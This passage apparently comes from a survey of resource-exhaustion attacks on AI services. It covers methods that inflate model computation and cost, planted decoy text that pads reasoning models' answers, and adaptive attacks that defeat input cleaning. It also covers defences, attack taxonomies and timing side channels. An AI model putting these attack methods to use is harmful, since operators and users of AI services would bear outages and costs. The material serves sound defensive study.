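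GateDrain slightly changes a picture to bring those two probabilities closer together. DeepSloth exploits the same weakness, but the GateDrain study also measured the effect on other users. The attack raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, so the same number of requests from the attacker created about 2.16 times as much cloud work.

The researchers then simulated the cloud queue, using processing times measured on a graphics processor. The service received 50 pictures per second, the cloud model could handle about 36.5, and the queue had room for 64. The table shows the delay that only the slowest 1% of ordinary users' cloud requests exceeded (the 99th percentile).

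| Attackers' share of all requests | Load on the cloud model | 99th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 | 165 ms |
| 40% | 0.93 | 834 ms |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1,738 ms |
| 60% to 80% | 1.07 to 1.22 | about 1,755 ms |

At a 50% share, the delay is more than ten times its normal length, although the attack only doubles the cloud work per request. The delay then stops rising because a full queue of 64 pictures takes 64 × 27.4 milliseconds, or about 1.75 seconds, to clear. Once the queue is full, the server turns requests away, so some users get no cloud answer.

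The often-quoted factor of 10.46 also depends on how requests arrive. Across the four arrival patterns the researchers tested, the delay under attack stayed between 1.6 and 1.7 seconds, but the factor ranged from 2.26 to 12.8 because the normal delay varied.

Attackers need to control a large share of the traffic in the simulation, half of it, because the service has spare capacity. If the same service received 70 pictures per second instead of 50, its normal load would be 0.88, and attackers would need only about 11% of the traffic to raise the load to 1.

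The attack also works without the device model's parameters. In one version, the attacker only observes whether a picture goes to the cloud, which the response time could reveal, and tries up to 30 random alterations. This sent 88.5% of pictures to the cloud. A single reusable alteration sent 79%. An attacker who can choose the pictures doesn't have to alter them, because 46% of ordinary ones already go to the cloud.

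The simulation processed one picture at a time and ignored network delays. A cloud service that processes pictures in batches would have a different capacity, so it would fail at a different load.

### Choosing the most expensive path

Other systems use one model's output to decide which models run next. In a traffic-monitoring system, a detector might send each person it finds to a face-recognition model and each car to a licence-plate reader. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this routing to multiply an attack's effect. In the paper's example, reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognising a face, so an attacker can add more load by causing false detections of cars than of people.

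AESOP ranks the possible paths by how much an attack could increase their computation, then alters the picture to send as many phantom objects as possible down the highest-ranked one. With full knowledge of the models, it increased one motorway-surveillance system's computation by a factor of 2,407, compared with 117 for the best attack aimed only at the detector on the same pictures. When the researchers prepared the alterations on a different detector, AESOP's factors across five systems fell to between 3.6 and 58.

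Those five systems used untrained or partly trained models, so their figures may not apply to real deployments. The researchers therefore built a more realistic traffic monitor from fully trained models. The table shows what happened when it processed ten pictures.

| Set-up | Pictures per second | Runs of the plate reader | Detections discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0% |
| Attack | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0% |
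| Attack, with batching and limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 96.7% |

Limiting the queues restored much of the speed because the system discards detections whenever a queue is full. However, it discards detections of real cars as well as phantom ones. An operator who watched only the number of pictures processed would think the system had largely recovered, while it was failing to record most of the cars on the road.

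A few attack pictures are enough to cause serious delays. The monitor normally took 151 seconds to process 100 pictures. With one attack picture among them it took about 314 seconds, so that picture alone took roughly as long as 100 ordinary ones. With ten attack pictures it took about 45 minutes.

### When the extra work becomes a bill

The same attack can cause an outage at one company and a large bill at another. In the queue example, expensive requests raised the load on a fixed server to 1.16, and the queue kept growing. If the owner instead used autoscaling, which rents more machines as demand rises, keeping the load at 0.8 would take 45% more capacity. The owner would pay 45% more, and users would notice little. Many owners set a maximum number of machines, in which case the attack would raise the bill up to that maximum and then cause an outage if the attack continued.

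An attacker with a flat subscription to a language model can cost the provider more than the subscription brings in. Suppose a month's access costs $20 and generating a million tokens costs the provider $10. ReasoningBomb's prompts produced replies of 18,759 tokens on average, so about 107 such replies would cost the provider the full $20.

Attacks through planted text give the attacker the greatest advantage, because other people send the requests. In the test with the largest relative increase, OverThink's decoy problems added about 7,280 reasoning tokens to an o1 answer, or about 7 cents at $10 per million tokens. If 100,000 user questions led an application to the planted page, the application's owner would pay an extra $7,280. The attacker would pay only to test and publish the decoy, regardless of the number of questions.

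To compare the two sides fairly, the survey by Gu and colleagues recommends separating an attacker's one-time cost of developing the attack from the cost of each attempt, and counting failed attempts. On the victim's side, only the additional cost should count, because ordinary requests cost money too. For an attack of *n* attempts, the comparison is then

victim's loss / attacker's cost = (*s* × *n* × *e*) / (*F* + *n* × *m*)

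where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, *e* is the extra cost of each success to the victim, *F* is the development cost and *m* is the cost of each attempt. A reusable prompt or image pattern spreads *F* over many attempts. An attack that needs a new search for every input has a high *m*, which can make it uneconomic even if its amplification factor is large. The ratio matters less when the attacker wants to cause physical harm. Someone trying to make a car crash may be willing to spend far more than the delay costs anyone in computing time.

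The added cost depends on the model's normal running cost as well as the factor, so a small factor can add more than a large one. In the tests on spiking neural networks, the reusable pattern with the lowest factor, 1.09, wasted the most energy because that network used the most to begin with. At one input per second, it would waste an estimated 25.5 kilojoules in a year, which is about 7 watt-hours, or roughly half a phone charge. That might shorten the life of a small battery-powered sensor, but it would be negligible for a data centre.

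Some attacks add computation without much delay, so an operator who monitors only response times could miss them. AESOP increased the measured computation of a smart-home system by a factor of 870 but only doubled its response time, because the system spent most of its time waiting for a language model. Li and colleagues infer that the computing bill would grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

That inference is probably too strong. The system's measured computation was normally only 3.25 billion operations per picture, while a 70-billion-parameter language model, the size used in these tests, needs roughly 140 billion per token. The measured total therefore can't include the language model. If the model's reply had 100 tokens, the attack would have increased the system's total computation by about 20%.

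### Which real outages were attacks?

The best-known suspected attacks on AI services were traffic floods. In November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had repeated outages. OpenAI attributed them to abnormal traffic resembling a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service at once. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. OpenAI's statement is fairly good evidence of a flood because the company could see its own traffic. The group's claim is weaker evidence of who sent it, since such groups gain publicity from taking credit.

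In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. The cause is harder to establish here because DeepSeek's app had just become one of the most downloaded in the United States, and a surge of real users may have contributed to the problems. An attack and a surge can look much the same from outside, and both may have happened at once.

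Neither company blamed inputs crafted to need unusual amounts of computation. The evidence for such inputs comes from experiments, including the tests of sponge examples on Microsoft's translator and repetitive prompts on a commercial language-model service. MITRE hasn't graded either Denial of AI Service or Cost Harvesting as a technique used in a real incident.

The lack of confirmed cases doesn't show that nobody has tried. A crafted request can look like a difficult but honest one, and a company may never publish why its servers ran out of memory or why it received a large bill. Operators could tell floods and crafted inputs apart more reliably if they recorded the computation each request used as well as the number of requests. Even then, a popular new feature that needs long answers could look like an attack with crafted inputs.

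## Which defences keep a model service available, and what do they cost?

An operator can rarely be sure which requests are attacks, so a defence that refuses, shortens or delays computationally heavy work will also affect some legitimate users. Its value depends on how many of these users it affects and how much work it prevents.

### Ordinary limits on accounts, requests and spending

Authentication ties each request to an account, which the operator can limit or close. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit software security organisation, recommends a rate limit for each user, API key or session. It also recommends a limit on total use, because an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. If users don't log in, the operator can use their network address or device as a rough substitute for an account.

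Rate limits can themselves deny service to people who need it. OWASP lists emergency dispatch, medical triage and security monitoring as cases where a limit might block safety-critical work.

Load balancing stops one busy machine from delaying everyone, but it doesn't reduce the total work. Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks describes a refinement that estimates how many tokens each request will need and sends it to a suitable group of machines. This avoids preparing every machine for the longest possible request, which would waste four to eight times the capacity for simultaneous requests. Its developers did not test the method against attackers.

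Spending caps address cost harvesting. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets. It cites Amazon's tools for sending an alarm or withdrawing access to its model service when spending passes a threshold. If the tool only sends an alarm, the service keeps running and the bill keeps growing. Withdrawing access automatically stops the spending but takes the service offline, so an attacker can cause an outage by using up the victim's budget.

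### Charging for work instead of requests

A limit on the number of requests counts a one-word answer the same as a 30,000-token answer. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that allowed replies of up to about 32,000 tokens. When ReasoningBomb prompts made up 1% of requests, they took 20.7% of the computing time, and at 5% they took 48.3%. An attacker could use this much computing time while sending fewer requests than many honest users.

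An operator can instead give each account an allowance of work that refills over time. If the allowance holds at most *B* units and refills at *R* units per second, the work that the account can use in *W* seconds is at most

*B* + *R* × *W*

With *B* at 20,000 tokens and *R* at 100 tokens per second, an account can use at most 26,000 tokens in a minute. That allows 26 replies of 1,000 tokens, but only one of 18,759 tokens, the average length that ReasoningBomb achieved.

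Tokens are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure all the work a request takes. A repetitive prompt that overloads a few experts can delay other users even if the reply has only one token. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends budgets for computation as well, with limits on each request's running time and memory. An operator who charges for computing time must decide how to divide a shared batch's time among its requests.

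The operator also doesn't know in advance how long a reply will be. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, therefore reserves the maximum number of tokens a call could use before it starts, then returns any unused tokens afterwards. Suppose a user has 10,000 tokens left in their quota and sends a 500-token prompt with a maximum reply of 4,000. The system reserves 4,500 tokens. If the reply is only 300 tokens long, it returns the unused 3,700. Without the reservation, a user could start many long requests at once before any of them counted towards the quota.

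An agent's token budget has to cover the whole task, not just each reply. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a global token cap that an agent can't get around by retrying, restarting or changing its name. If a step would exceed the budget, the system refuses it and records the reason instead of silently shortening the output.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) adds an alarm for sudden growth. Agents usually resend the conversation so far with each call, so the owner pays for a long tool result again on every later turn. The middle of the paper's three settings allows 50,000 prompt tokens per session, 20,000 per turn and 15 tool calls in total. The alarm goes off if the prompt grows in one turn by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than 2,000 tokens if the increase is also more than three times the length of the first prompt.

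These numbers are hard to choose. As *OTora* (2026) points out, a tight budget cuts off legitimate long tasks, while a loose one misses an attack that adds a little work at each of many steps. Per-account quotas also work badly against planted text such as OverThink's decoys, because the extra tokens count against innocent users whose questions happened to lead the model to the page containing it.

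### Why the position of a cap matters

An admission cap limits the work entering a processing stage. For example, the operator of an object detector might pass only the 1,000 most confident candidate boxes to NMS, the step that removes duplicates. NMS then makes at most 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons, instead of nearly 50 million for 10,000 boxes.

An emission cap limits how many results a stage can output. In a test discussed in the survey by Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the maximum number of boxes that a YOLO detector returns from 300 to 10. Under four attacks, the number of boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the normal 5. But the software applies this cap after NMS, so the result doesn't show that the cap reduced NMS computation. The cap does protect later stages from excess boxes in each frame, though it would also discard real objects in a street scene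 with more than ten.

A limit on the length of a language model's reply also limits the computation used to generate it, because each output token requires another round of computation. The limit doesn't cover prefill, when the model processes the prompt, so the operator needs a separate limit on prompt length.

### Controls on reasoning, from strongest to weakest

A hard limit on reasoning tokens is the strongest control. The serving software counts the tokens and stops the model at the limit, whatever the prompt contains.

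Gu and colleagues rank statistical stopping next. One such method, Conformal Thinking, ends the reasoning when the model's confidence in its answer is high enough, or when more reasoning seems unlikely to help. Its statistical guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, which an attacker may break by choosing unusual prompts.

Developers can also adjust a model to reason more briefly. CoT-Valve finds a direction in the model's parameters that controls the length of its reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the average length from 741 tokens to 225, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. A lower average on ordinary problems doesn't limit how long the model can reason about a hostile one.

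An instruction in the prompt is the weakest control on reply length, because the model may exceed the requested length and an attacker who writes the prompt can remove or contradict the instruction. TALE gives the model a token budget based on the estimated difficulty of the question. Concise CoT adds an instruction to be brief, which shortened replies by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics.

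Developers built most of these softer methods to save money on ordinary requests, and how well they resist deliberate attacks is largely unknown. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), defences built specifically for reasoning that never ends are largely absent. Some existing methods interrupt mild repetition, but one regenerates the text and can get stuck in a loop itself. Another looks for words that signal reconsideration, so an attacker can evade it by making the model use different ones.

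*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes a more targeted method, RADAR, which uses changes in the model's attention to the prompt and to its own text to decide when to intervene. The evaluation measures both how well RADAR suppresses attacks and how much useful reasoning it preserves. Both measurements are necessary because a method could suppress every attack by stopping the model after one sentence.

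### Keeping an object tracker on time

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, developed a defence against SlowTrack, which fills a tracker's memory with phantom objects. TrackShield limits how many remembered objects and new detections enter each of the tracker's three matching steps. The researchers set the limits at about the 99th percentile of the numbers in normal video. In the main test, the three steps could together consider at most

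24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs per frame, however many phantoms the attack created. These caps are always on. TrackShield also monitors the tracker for unusual growth. It responds first by admitting fewer new objects, and then, if the growth continues, by deleting those that are recent or poorly matched.

The table shows results on a small computer for robots and vehicles.

| Set-up | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms in total |
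|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

In normal conditions, TrackShield added about a millisecond per frame and lowered a standard tracking accuracy score from 57.57 to 56.51. With the monitor at its most sensitive setting, the score fell to 17.43 even without an attack, because TrackShield kept deleting real objects that had just appeared.

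TrackShield kept the tracker on time under attack but did not keep it useful. In a separate accuracy test, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real objects and reported 189,508 false ones. TrackShield removed nearly all the false objects, but the tracker then missed 12,047 of the real ones (99.8%). Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but poor result at least gives other parts of the vehicle a chance to respond, whereas a late one leaves them acting on old information. This benefit depends on another component detecting that the tracker is missing almost everything, because the vehicle could otherwise treat an empty list of pedestrians as an empty road.

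### Sharing a busy server

Scheduling can stop one user's expensive requests from delaying everyone else's. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user of a language model a separate queue and a reputation score. The system measures each request's running time, memory, processor use and length, and compares them with those of normal requests. Users whose requests look abnormal lose reputation and wait longer for their next turn. New users start with a full score, so an attacker could regain one by opening new accounts.

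Reputation also determines when the system starts trying to end a reply. For a user with score *S*, that length is

*L*min + (*S* / *S*₀) × (*L*max − *L*min)

where *S*₀ is the starting score, *L*max is the system's maximum and *L*min is twice the average reply length. If the average is 300 tokens and the maximum is 4,000, a user with half the starting score gets 600 + 0.5 × 3,400 = 2,300 tokens. Beyond that point, PD3F makes the end-of-sequence token more likely. This is a soft limit, so the operator still needs the hard maximum.

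In tests with three attacks, the defence usually gave ordinary users more than four times the throughput of a first-come, first-served queue. The largest improvement was nearly 500%. Without an attack, throughput rose on four of the six models but fell by about 40% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is a large loss for an operator who is rarely attacked.

Bounded Escalation protects a cloud model that handles difficult pictures sent by small devices. Gu and colleagues designed it against GateDrain, an attack that makes easy pictures look difficult. Bounded Escalation gives every account an allowance, reserves half the queue for authenticated users and serves them first. An optional global budget limits the total work from unauthenticated users. If the system rejects a picture, the user gets the answer the device's smaller model already produced.

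The global budget matters because an attacker can open many accounts. With the study's settings, one account can send about 46 pictures per minute to the cloud, so 250 accounts could send about 11,600. The global budget limits the total to about 917, however many accounts there are.

The researchers tested each part in a simulated queue with the attack spread over 250 accounts. The delays in the table are 99th percentiles for legitimate users' requests that the cloud accepted.

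| Defence | Delay, authenticated users | Delay, all legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowance per account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation, no global budget | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global budget | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

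When the same flood came from only 25 accounts, per-account allowances cut authenticated users' delay to 252 milliseconds. Giving authenticated users priority protected them in both cases, but made other users wait longer than with no defence.

Only the global budget cut the delay for all legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. It did so partly by rejecting more than half of the legitimate requests from people without accounts, and the delay figures exclude those requests. These people got the smaller model's answers, so the estimated accuracy for all legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. The attacker still received 59% of the cloud model's work.

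A looser global budget rejected only about 3% of these requests, but the delay rose to about 1.5 seconds. In the same tests, a global limit alone performed almost as well as the complete system at the standard setting, with a delay of 94 milliseconds and 51.9% of legitimate unauthenticated requests rejected. The full design's advantage is that it still protects authenticated users when the operator loosens the budget. It is therefore much better suited to a service where most people log in than to one open to anyone.

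### Detecting attacks and cleaning inputs

Operators could avoid these losses if they could recognise attacks reliably. Liu and colleagues tested detectors that examined prompts, the first part of the reply, or both. The detectors caught every prompt from two earlier attacks but missed the great majority of ReasoningBomb's prompts, which read like ordinary puzzles. One of the two earlier attacks, AutoDoS, was also among the three used to test PD3F, so PD3F's reported detection accuracy of over 99% may not hold for subtler attacks.

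Later detectors may do better by following the reasoning as the model writes it. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind against the OverThink and Deadlock attacks on 100 questions. In the same tests, two existing detectors reduced token counts only moderately. A monitor also uses computation, and an attacker may be able to overload it, as the attacks on guard models showed.

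Gu and colleagues distinguish detectors from caps. An attacker can study a detector's mistakes and design inputs that exploit them, but can't disguise an input to get past a cap, because a cap doesn't classify requests. The operator decides where to set the cap, which also restricts honest users who exceed it.

Input cleaning tries to remove an attack without identifying it. The operator might compress, blur or resize every picture before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the attacker's small changes. In one test that the survey describes, randomly resizing pictures reduced NMS time on an attacked detector by 90%. Another method, DefQ, adjusts JPEG compression to remove the changes made by DeepSloth, an attack that stops networks from finishing early. DefQ restored early finishes for more than 85% of pictures.

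These results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning. In the GateDrain study, Gu and colleagues tested 12 cleaning settings, including JPEG compression, added noise and resizing. Even the best still let the original attack send 85.6% of pictures to the cloud. The researchers then included the cleaning in the attacker's search. For random cleaning, they averaged the gradient over several versions of the picture. For steps without a useful gradient, such as compression, they approximated one. This adapted attack sent at least 99.8% of pictures to the cloud under every setting.

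At its strongest settings, cleaning also lowered the small model's accuracy on unattacked pictures by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of them sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, adding to the load it was supposed to reduce. DefQ's developers expected such methods to withstand adaptive attacks. The study did not test DefQ itself, but it makes that expectation much less plausible.

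Another defence is to train the model on attack examples. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, *Can't Slow me Down* raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second this way. In a language model that can stop early, similar training returned the average stopping point to normal but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by about 8 to 18 points.

### Truncated answers and forced fallbacks

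A low token limit reduces the harm from long replies but also cuts off legitimate ones. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, one attack halved ordinary throughput when the limit was about 32,000 tokens, but reduced it by only 28.5% when the limit was about 4,000. The competition mathematics problems in the same study took nearly 12,000 tokens on average, so a 4,000-token limit would stop many of those answers before the model had finished reasoning. The user might then pay for the tokens and receive no solution. A service could set different limits for different tasks, but an attacker would then choose the task with the highest limit.

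An attacker can also trigger a fallback. Some systems check whether a prediction is reliable and decline to answer if it isn't, so an attacker can deny service by making inputs look unreliable. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a related attack in which short spoken phrases that sounded like safety warnings made a robot stop in up to 98.3% of attempts. Stopping may be the right response to a real warning, but it lets anyone within earshot halt the robot. Before adding a fallback, an operator needs to consider what would happen if an attacker kept it active all day.

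### What no study has tested end to end

Capping separate parts of a system doesn't limit the whole system. In one test, Gu and colleagues added TrackShield to BoT-SORT, a tracker that uses another network to recognise objects by their appearance. The caps worked as intended, reducing tracking time from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, but the recognition network still took about 10.85 of those seconds because it ran before the caps.

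None of the studies described here tested a complete service against an attacker who adapts to all of its defences. The Bounded Escalation tests went furthest in varying the attacker's behaviour. The attacker used up to 2,500 accounts and either sent requests in bursts or kept each account close to its limit, and the 99th-percentile delay for authenticated users stayed below 90 milliseconds. But these tests used the same simplified queue as the GateDrain attack tests, and the attacker didn't adapt the pictures, accounts and timing together. The TrackShield tests used attack frames prepared against an undefended tracker, and the PD3F tests ran on local servers with simulated users.

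It is therefore unknown how well token quotas, stage caps, scheduling and spending limits work together under real traffic, or how many legitimate requests the combination would reject.

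## Is model inversion a form of denial of service?

Most published schemes classify attacks by the harm they do, and by that standard model inversion is not a form of denial of service. The two could share a category in a scheme based on how attackers reach a model, because an attacker can attempt either from an ordinary account and limits on queries help against both.

### Where the published schemes put each attack

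CoSAI (2025), an industry coalition for AI security, links its own list of AI risks to other schemes. It matches ATLAS's inversion technique with Sensitive Data Disclosure, and matches Denial of AI Service and Cost Harvesting with a separate risk, Denial of ML Service. CoSAI describes these matches as a best effort that the other organisations have not endorsed.

OWASP's guidance on input threats separates disclosure of sensitive data from resource exhaustion. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers model inversion under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Its 2023 Top 10 for machine learning has a separate entry for inversion but none for denial of service.

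Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk AI systems. It calls for measures against "confidentiality attacks", which would include inversion. It doesn't name latency attacks, but it requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's performance.

| Scheme | Model inversion | Denial of service or latency attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) | Privacy compromises | Availability violations |
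| ATLAS (MITRE) | Exfiltration | Impact |
| CoSAI risk map | Sensitive Data Disclosure | Denial of ML Service |
| Google's SAIF | Not named; closest is Sensitive Data Disclosure | Denial of ML Service |
| OWASP, input threats | Sensitive data disclosure through use | AI resource exhaustion |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Unbounded Consumption (2025 edition) |
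| OWASP Top 10 for machine learning (2023) | Model Inversion Attack | No entry |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Confidentiality attacks | Not named |
| Wang and Luan | Attacks from model to data | No class |

None of these schemes classifies model inversion as denial of service, though two of them allow an attack to appear in more than one category. The NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because planted text can cause all three kinds of harm, but it lists data reconstruction only under privacy. ATLAS lists its technique for evading a model under three tactics, but lists inversion only under exfiltration.

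CoSAI's document sorts the same 15 risks in several ways, some of which group the two attacks together. Denial of ML Service and Sensitive Data Disclosure both arise while a model is running, and developers should test for both before release. Outsiders, API customers and ordinary users can cause either. But when CoSAI sorts by impact, it lists Denial of ML Service under availability and Sensitive Data Disclosure under confidentiality and privacy. The two also fall under different headings in STRIDE, Microsoft's general classification of security threats, where Denial of ML Service is the only one of the 15 risks under denial of service.

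Inversion is easier to distinguish from denial of service than to place in one of Google's two categories of sensitive-data risk. Sensitive Data Disclosure concerns data from training, tuning or prompts, while Inferred Sensitive Data concerns facts about people that the training data did not contain. The warfarin attack fits both categories because it exposed patients whether or not their records were in the training data. CoSAI found no ATLAS technique that directly matches Inferred Sensitive Data. Clarifying the distinction between these categories would improve the classification of inversion more than refining the boundary with denial of service.

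### The case for grouping them

Denial of service and model inversion can use almost the same search program. Shumailov and colleagues' search for sponge examples and the black-box version of MIRROR both use a genetic algorithm. The sponge search ranks inputs by response time or energy use, while MIRROR ranks them by confidence score. Both kinds of attack can take tens of thousands of queries or more.

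Both attacks might therefore look much the same to an operator, as a long series of odd inputs from one account or a group of accounts. The same monitoring could catch either attack before the operator knew which it was. OWASP recommends monitoring, rate limits and access control against both. It also says that rate limits should slow down the experiments that many attacks depend on, as well as prevent resource exhaustion.

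A small company with one engineer might find one checklist item, "limit and watch the use of the model", more useful than two that begin with the same work. OWASP already has a suitable name for this group, "input threats", which also covers prompt injection and inputs that make a model give wrong answers. The name refers to the method the attacks share, without implying that they all cause outages.

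### What "unbounded consumption" joins together

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the closest precedent for a mixed category. The first version, from 2023, had separate entries for denial of service and model theft. The 2025 edition put both under Unbounded Consumption, which covers applications that let users run excessive, uncontrolled inferences. The entry includes overload, large bills and copying a model through its API. It also recommends restricting access to token probabilities, which protects information but not capacity.

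This category groups items that cause different harms but all involve a missing limit on use. By that reasoning, it could also include an inversion attack that needs tens of thousands of queries, but OWASP lists inversion under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

Google's list also links these two risks, though less obviously. The only control it names for either Denial of ML Service or Model Reverse Engineering, its term for recreating a model from its inputs and outputs, is application access management. It does not list that control for Sensitive Data Disclosure.

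Model copying fits a category about excessive use better than inversion does, because a useful copy usually takes many queries. According to MITRE, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send more than 16 million queries to Anthropic's Claude, and trained their own models on the answers. That averages roughly 670 queries per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account per day might not have stopped such a campaign. Even at this volume, MITRE classified the queries by what the companies gained from them. The seven steps it lists for the campaign include model extraction and theft of intellectual property, but not Denial of AI Service or Cost Harvesting.

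Model inversion depends less on query volume than denial of service does. Some inversion attacks need only a few queries per person, and an attacker who has the model's parameters needs none. MITRE warns that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests or run on an offline copy of the model.

### Why shared access is not enough

Relying on query access does not make model inversion a form of denial of service, because many other attacks rely on it too. Vassilev and colleagues list query access as the capability behind energy-latency attacks, privacy attacks that need no inside knowledge, and black-box evasion, in which an attacker makes a model give a wrong answer. Someone who uses queries to find a picture of a melanoma that a clinic's classifier calls harmless has not made the classifier unavailable. Sharing a defence with denial of service is not enough either.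 MITRE recommends query limits against 16 techniques and sub-techniques, including membership inference and the search for false statements that a language model tends to make up.

A successful inversion leaves the service running. In the clinic example, a denial attack harms the doctors and patients waiting for an answer, while inversion harms the people whose data the model learned from, who may never have used the service and have no way of noticing. The operator can end an outage by blocking the attack or adding capacity, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a reconstructed face. The harm from a delayed diagnosis may also outlast the outage.

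The defences also differ, although some limits and monitoring apply to both attacks. MITRE recommends less detailed outputs against inversion but not against denial. Rounding a score from 0.9312 to 0.93 saves a negligible amount of computation. MITRE recommends limits on each request's computation, memory and output against denial and cost harvesting, but not against inversion.

Token caps can limit denial of service without stopping model inversion. A cap of 4,000 tokens would prevent most of the computation in an average ReasoningBomb reply, but it would not affect PILS, which used the probabilities for only 64 tokens. Even cutting every reply to one token would not stop the 2023 attack by Morris and colleagues. An image classifier has no output tokens to cap.

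A rate limit can defend against both attacks, but it has to be far stricter to protect privacy than to keep the service available. The service in the earlier example can handle 1,000 requests per second and has 400 to spare. If the operator allows each account 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with 100 accounts can send 100,000 queries spread evenly over the day. This adds about 1.2 queries per second, or 0.3% of the spare capacity, which no legitimate user would notice. But 100,000 queries are enough for the whole set-up stage of black-box MIRROR.

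One attack can also enable another and still be a distinct attack. Wang and Luan note that an attacker who has copied a model can use the copy for inversion, but they classify copying and inversion separately. A company might notice heavy traffic while the attacker copies its model but see nothing during the inversion, which would happen on the attacker's own computer.

Classifying inversion as denial would affect who deals with it. Google assigns Denial of ML Service only to those who build products on a model. It assigns Sensitive Data Disclosure to the model's creators as well, and the controls for that risk include privacy-enhancing technologies. A company that treated inversion as a kind of denial might limit access to its product and never ask whether the creator had trained the model to reveal less. It might also test only uptime and response time, and a service can do well on both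 while its answers reveal private data.

OWASP recommends using a smaller model to defend against inversion, because a model with less capacity is less able to store details of individual training examples. An operator could mistake this for a defence against denial of service too, because a smaller model usually needs less computation per request. But if computation falls by the same proportion for ordinary and attack inputs, the amplification factor stays the same.

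### Running time as a target and as a clue

The closest technical link between denial of service and information theft is that a model's running time can depend on its input. In a latency attack, the attacker chooses an input that takes the model a long time to process. In a timing side-channel attack, the attacker measures how long the model takes to process someone else's input and uses that time to infer information about the input.

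The second attack uses the same reasoning as the warfarin study. Suppose that 10% of the questions sent to a chatbot are medical, and that 80% of medical questions but only 20% of others get a slow reply. An observer who sees a slow reply can calculate

P(medical | slow) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

One slow reply triples the probability that the question was medical, but doesn't prove it was. A conversation contains many replies, and each can add a little information.

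Running time can also reveal information about a model's confidence, even if the service returns only a label. If a multi-exit network has four exits and the attacker can tell their response times apart, each response reveals up to two bits of this information. An attacker could in principle use it to guide an inversion.

Timing can also help an attacker deny service. In the Fill and Squeeze attack, the attacker learns about the server's memory from the time between tokens and causes delays by sending extra requests.

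In their survey, Gu and colleagues separate timing side channels from latency attacks because an observer doesn't need to make the model do any extra work. For the same reason, they don't count timing side channels among the attacks that a work budget could address.

Suppose a model's answers take between 20 and 500 milliseconds. If the operator stops every request at 100 milliseconds, this limits a latency attack, but an observer can still distinguish a 20-millisecond answer from an 80-millisecond one. If the operator also holds every finished answer until 100 milliseconds have passed, the timing differences disappear, but every user waits the full 100 milliseconds and the added delay doesn't reduce the computation.

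A more thorough remedy is to make the model do the same amount of computation for every input. An attacker could then neither increase the work for one input nor learn much from its running time. However, a network that normally skips half its work would need twice as much computation for ordinary use. For a language model, the operator would also have to make every reply equally long, which is hardly practical.

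### The leak from speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by using a faster method, often a smaller model, to guess several tokens ahead. The large model checks all the guesses in one round. It keeps those before the first mistake and adds one token of its own. With three guesses per round, a round produces between one and four tokens. A 12-token reply therefore takes three rounds if every guess is right and 12 if every guess is wrong. At 30 milliseconds per round, that is 90 or 360 milliseconds.

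The guesses are right more often for predictable text, so the pattern of fast and slow rounds depends on what the model is writing. Many services send tokens to the user as soon as they are ready. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the network can still see the size and timing of each packet and may be able to work out how many tokens each round produced.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested this leak in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. Their attacker had a list of 50 possible prompts and used the traffic to guess which one a user had sent. With four methods of speculative decoding, and with the model's randomness set low, the attacker was right more than 75% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the timing of encrypted traffic to identify a conversation's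 topic, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision on open-source systems.

Picking one prompt from a list of 50 is much easier than recovering a prompt the attacker has never seen, so the first result is closer to recognition than to reconstruction. The leak could still matter a great deal to someone who asked about a particular illness. The attacker only has to watch the traffic and needs no query access to the victim's session.

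Wei and colleagues proposed padding the packets to hide their size and combining the tokens from several rounds before sending them. Padding uses more bandwidth, and combining tokens makes the text appear in larger, less frequent pieces, but neither reduces the model's computation.

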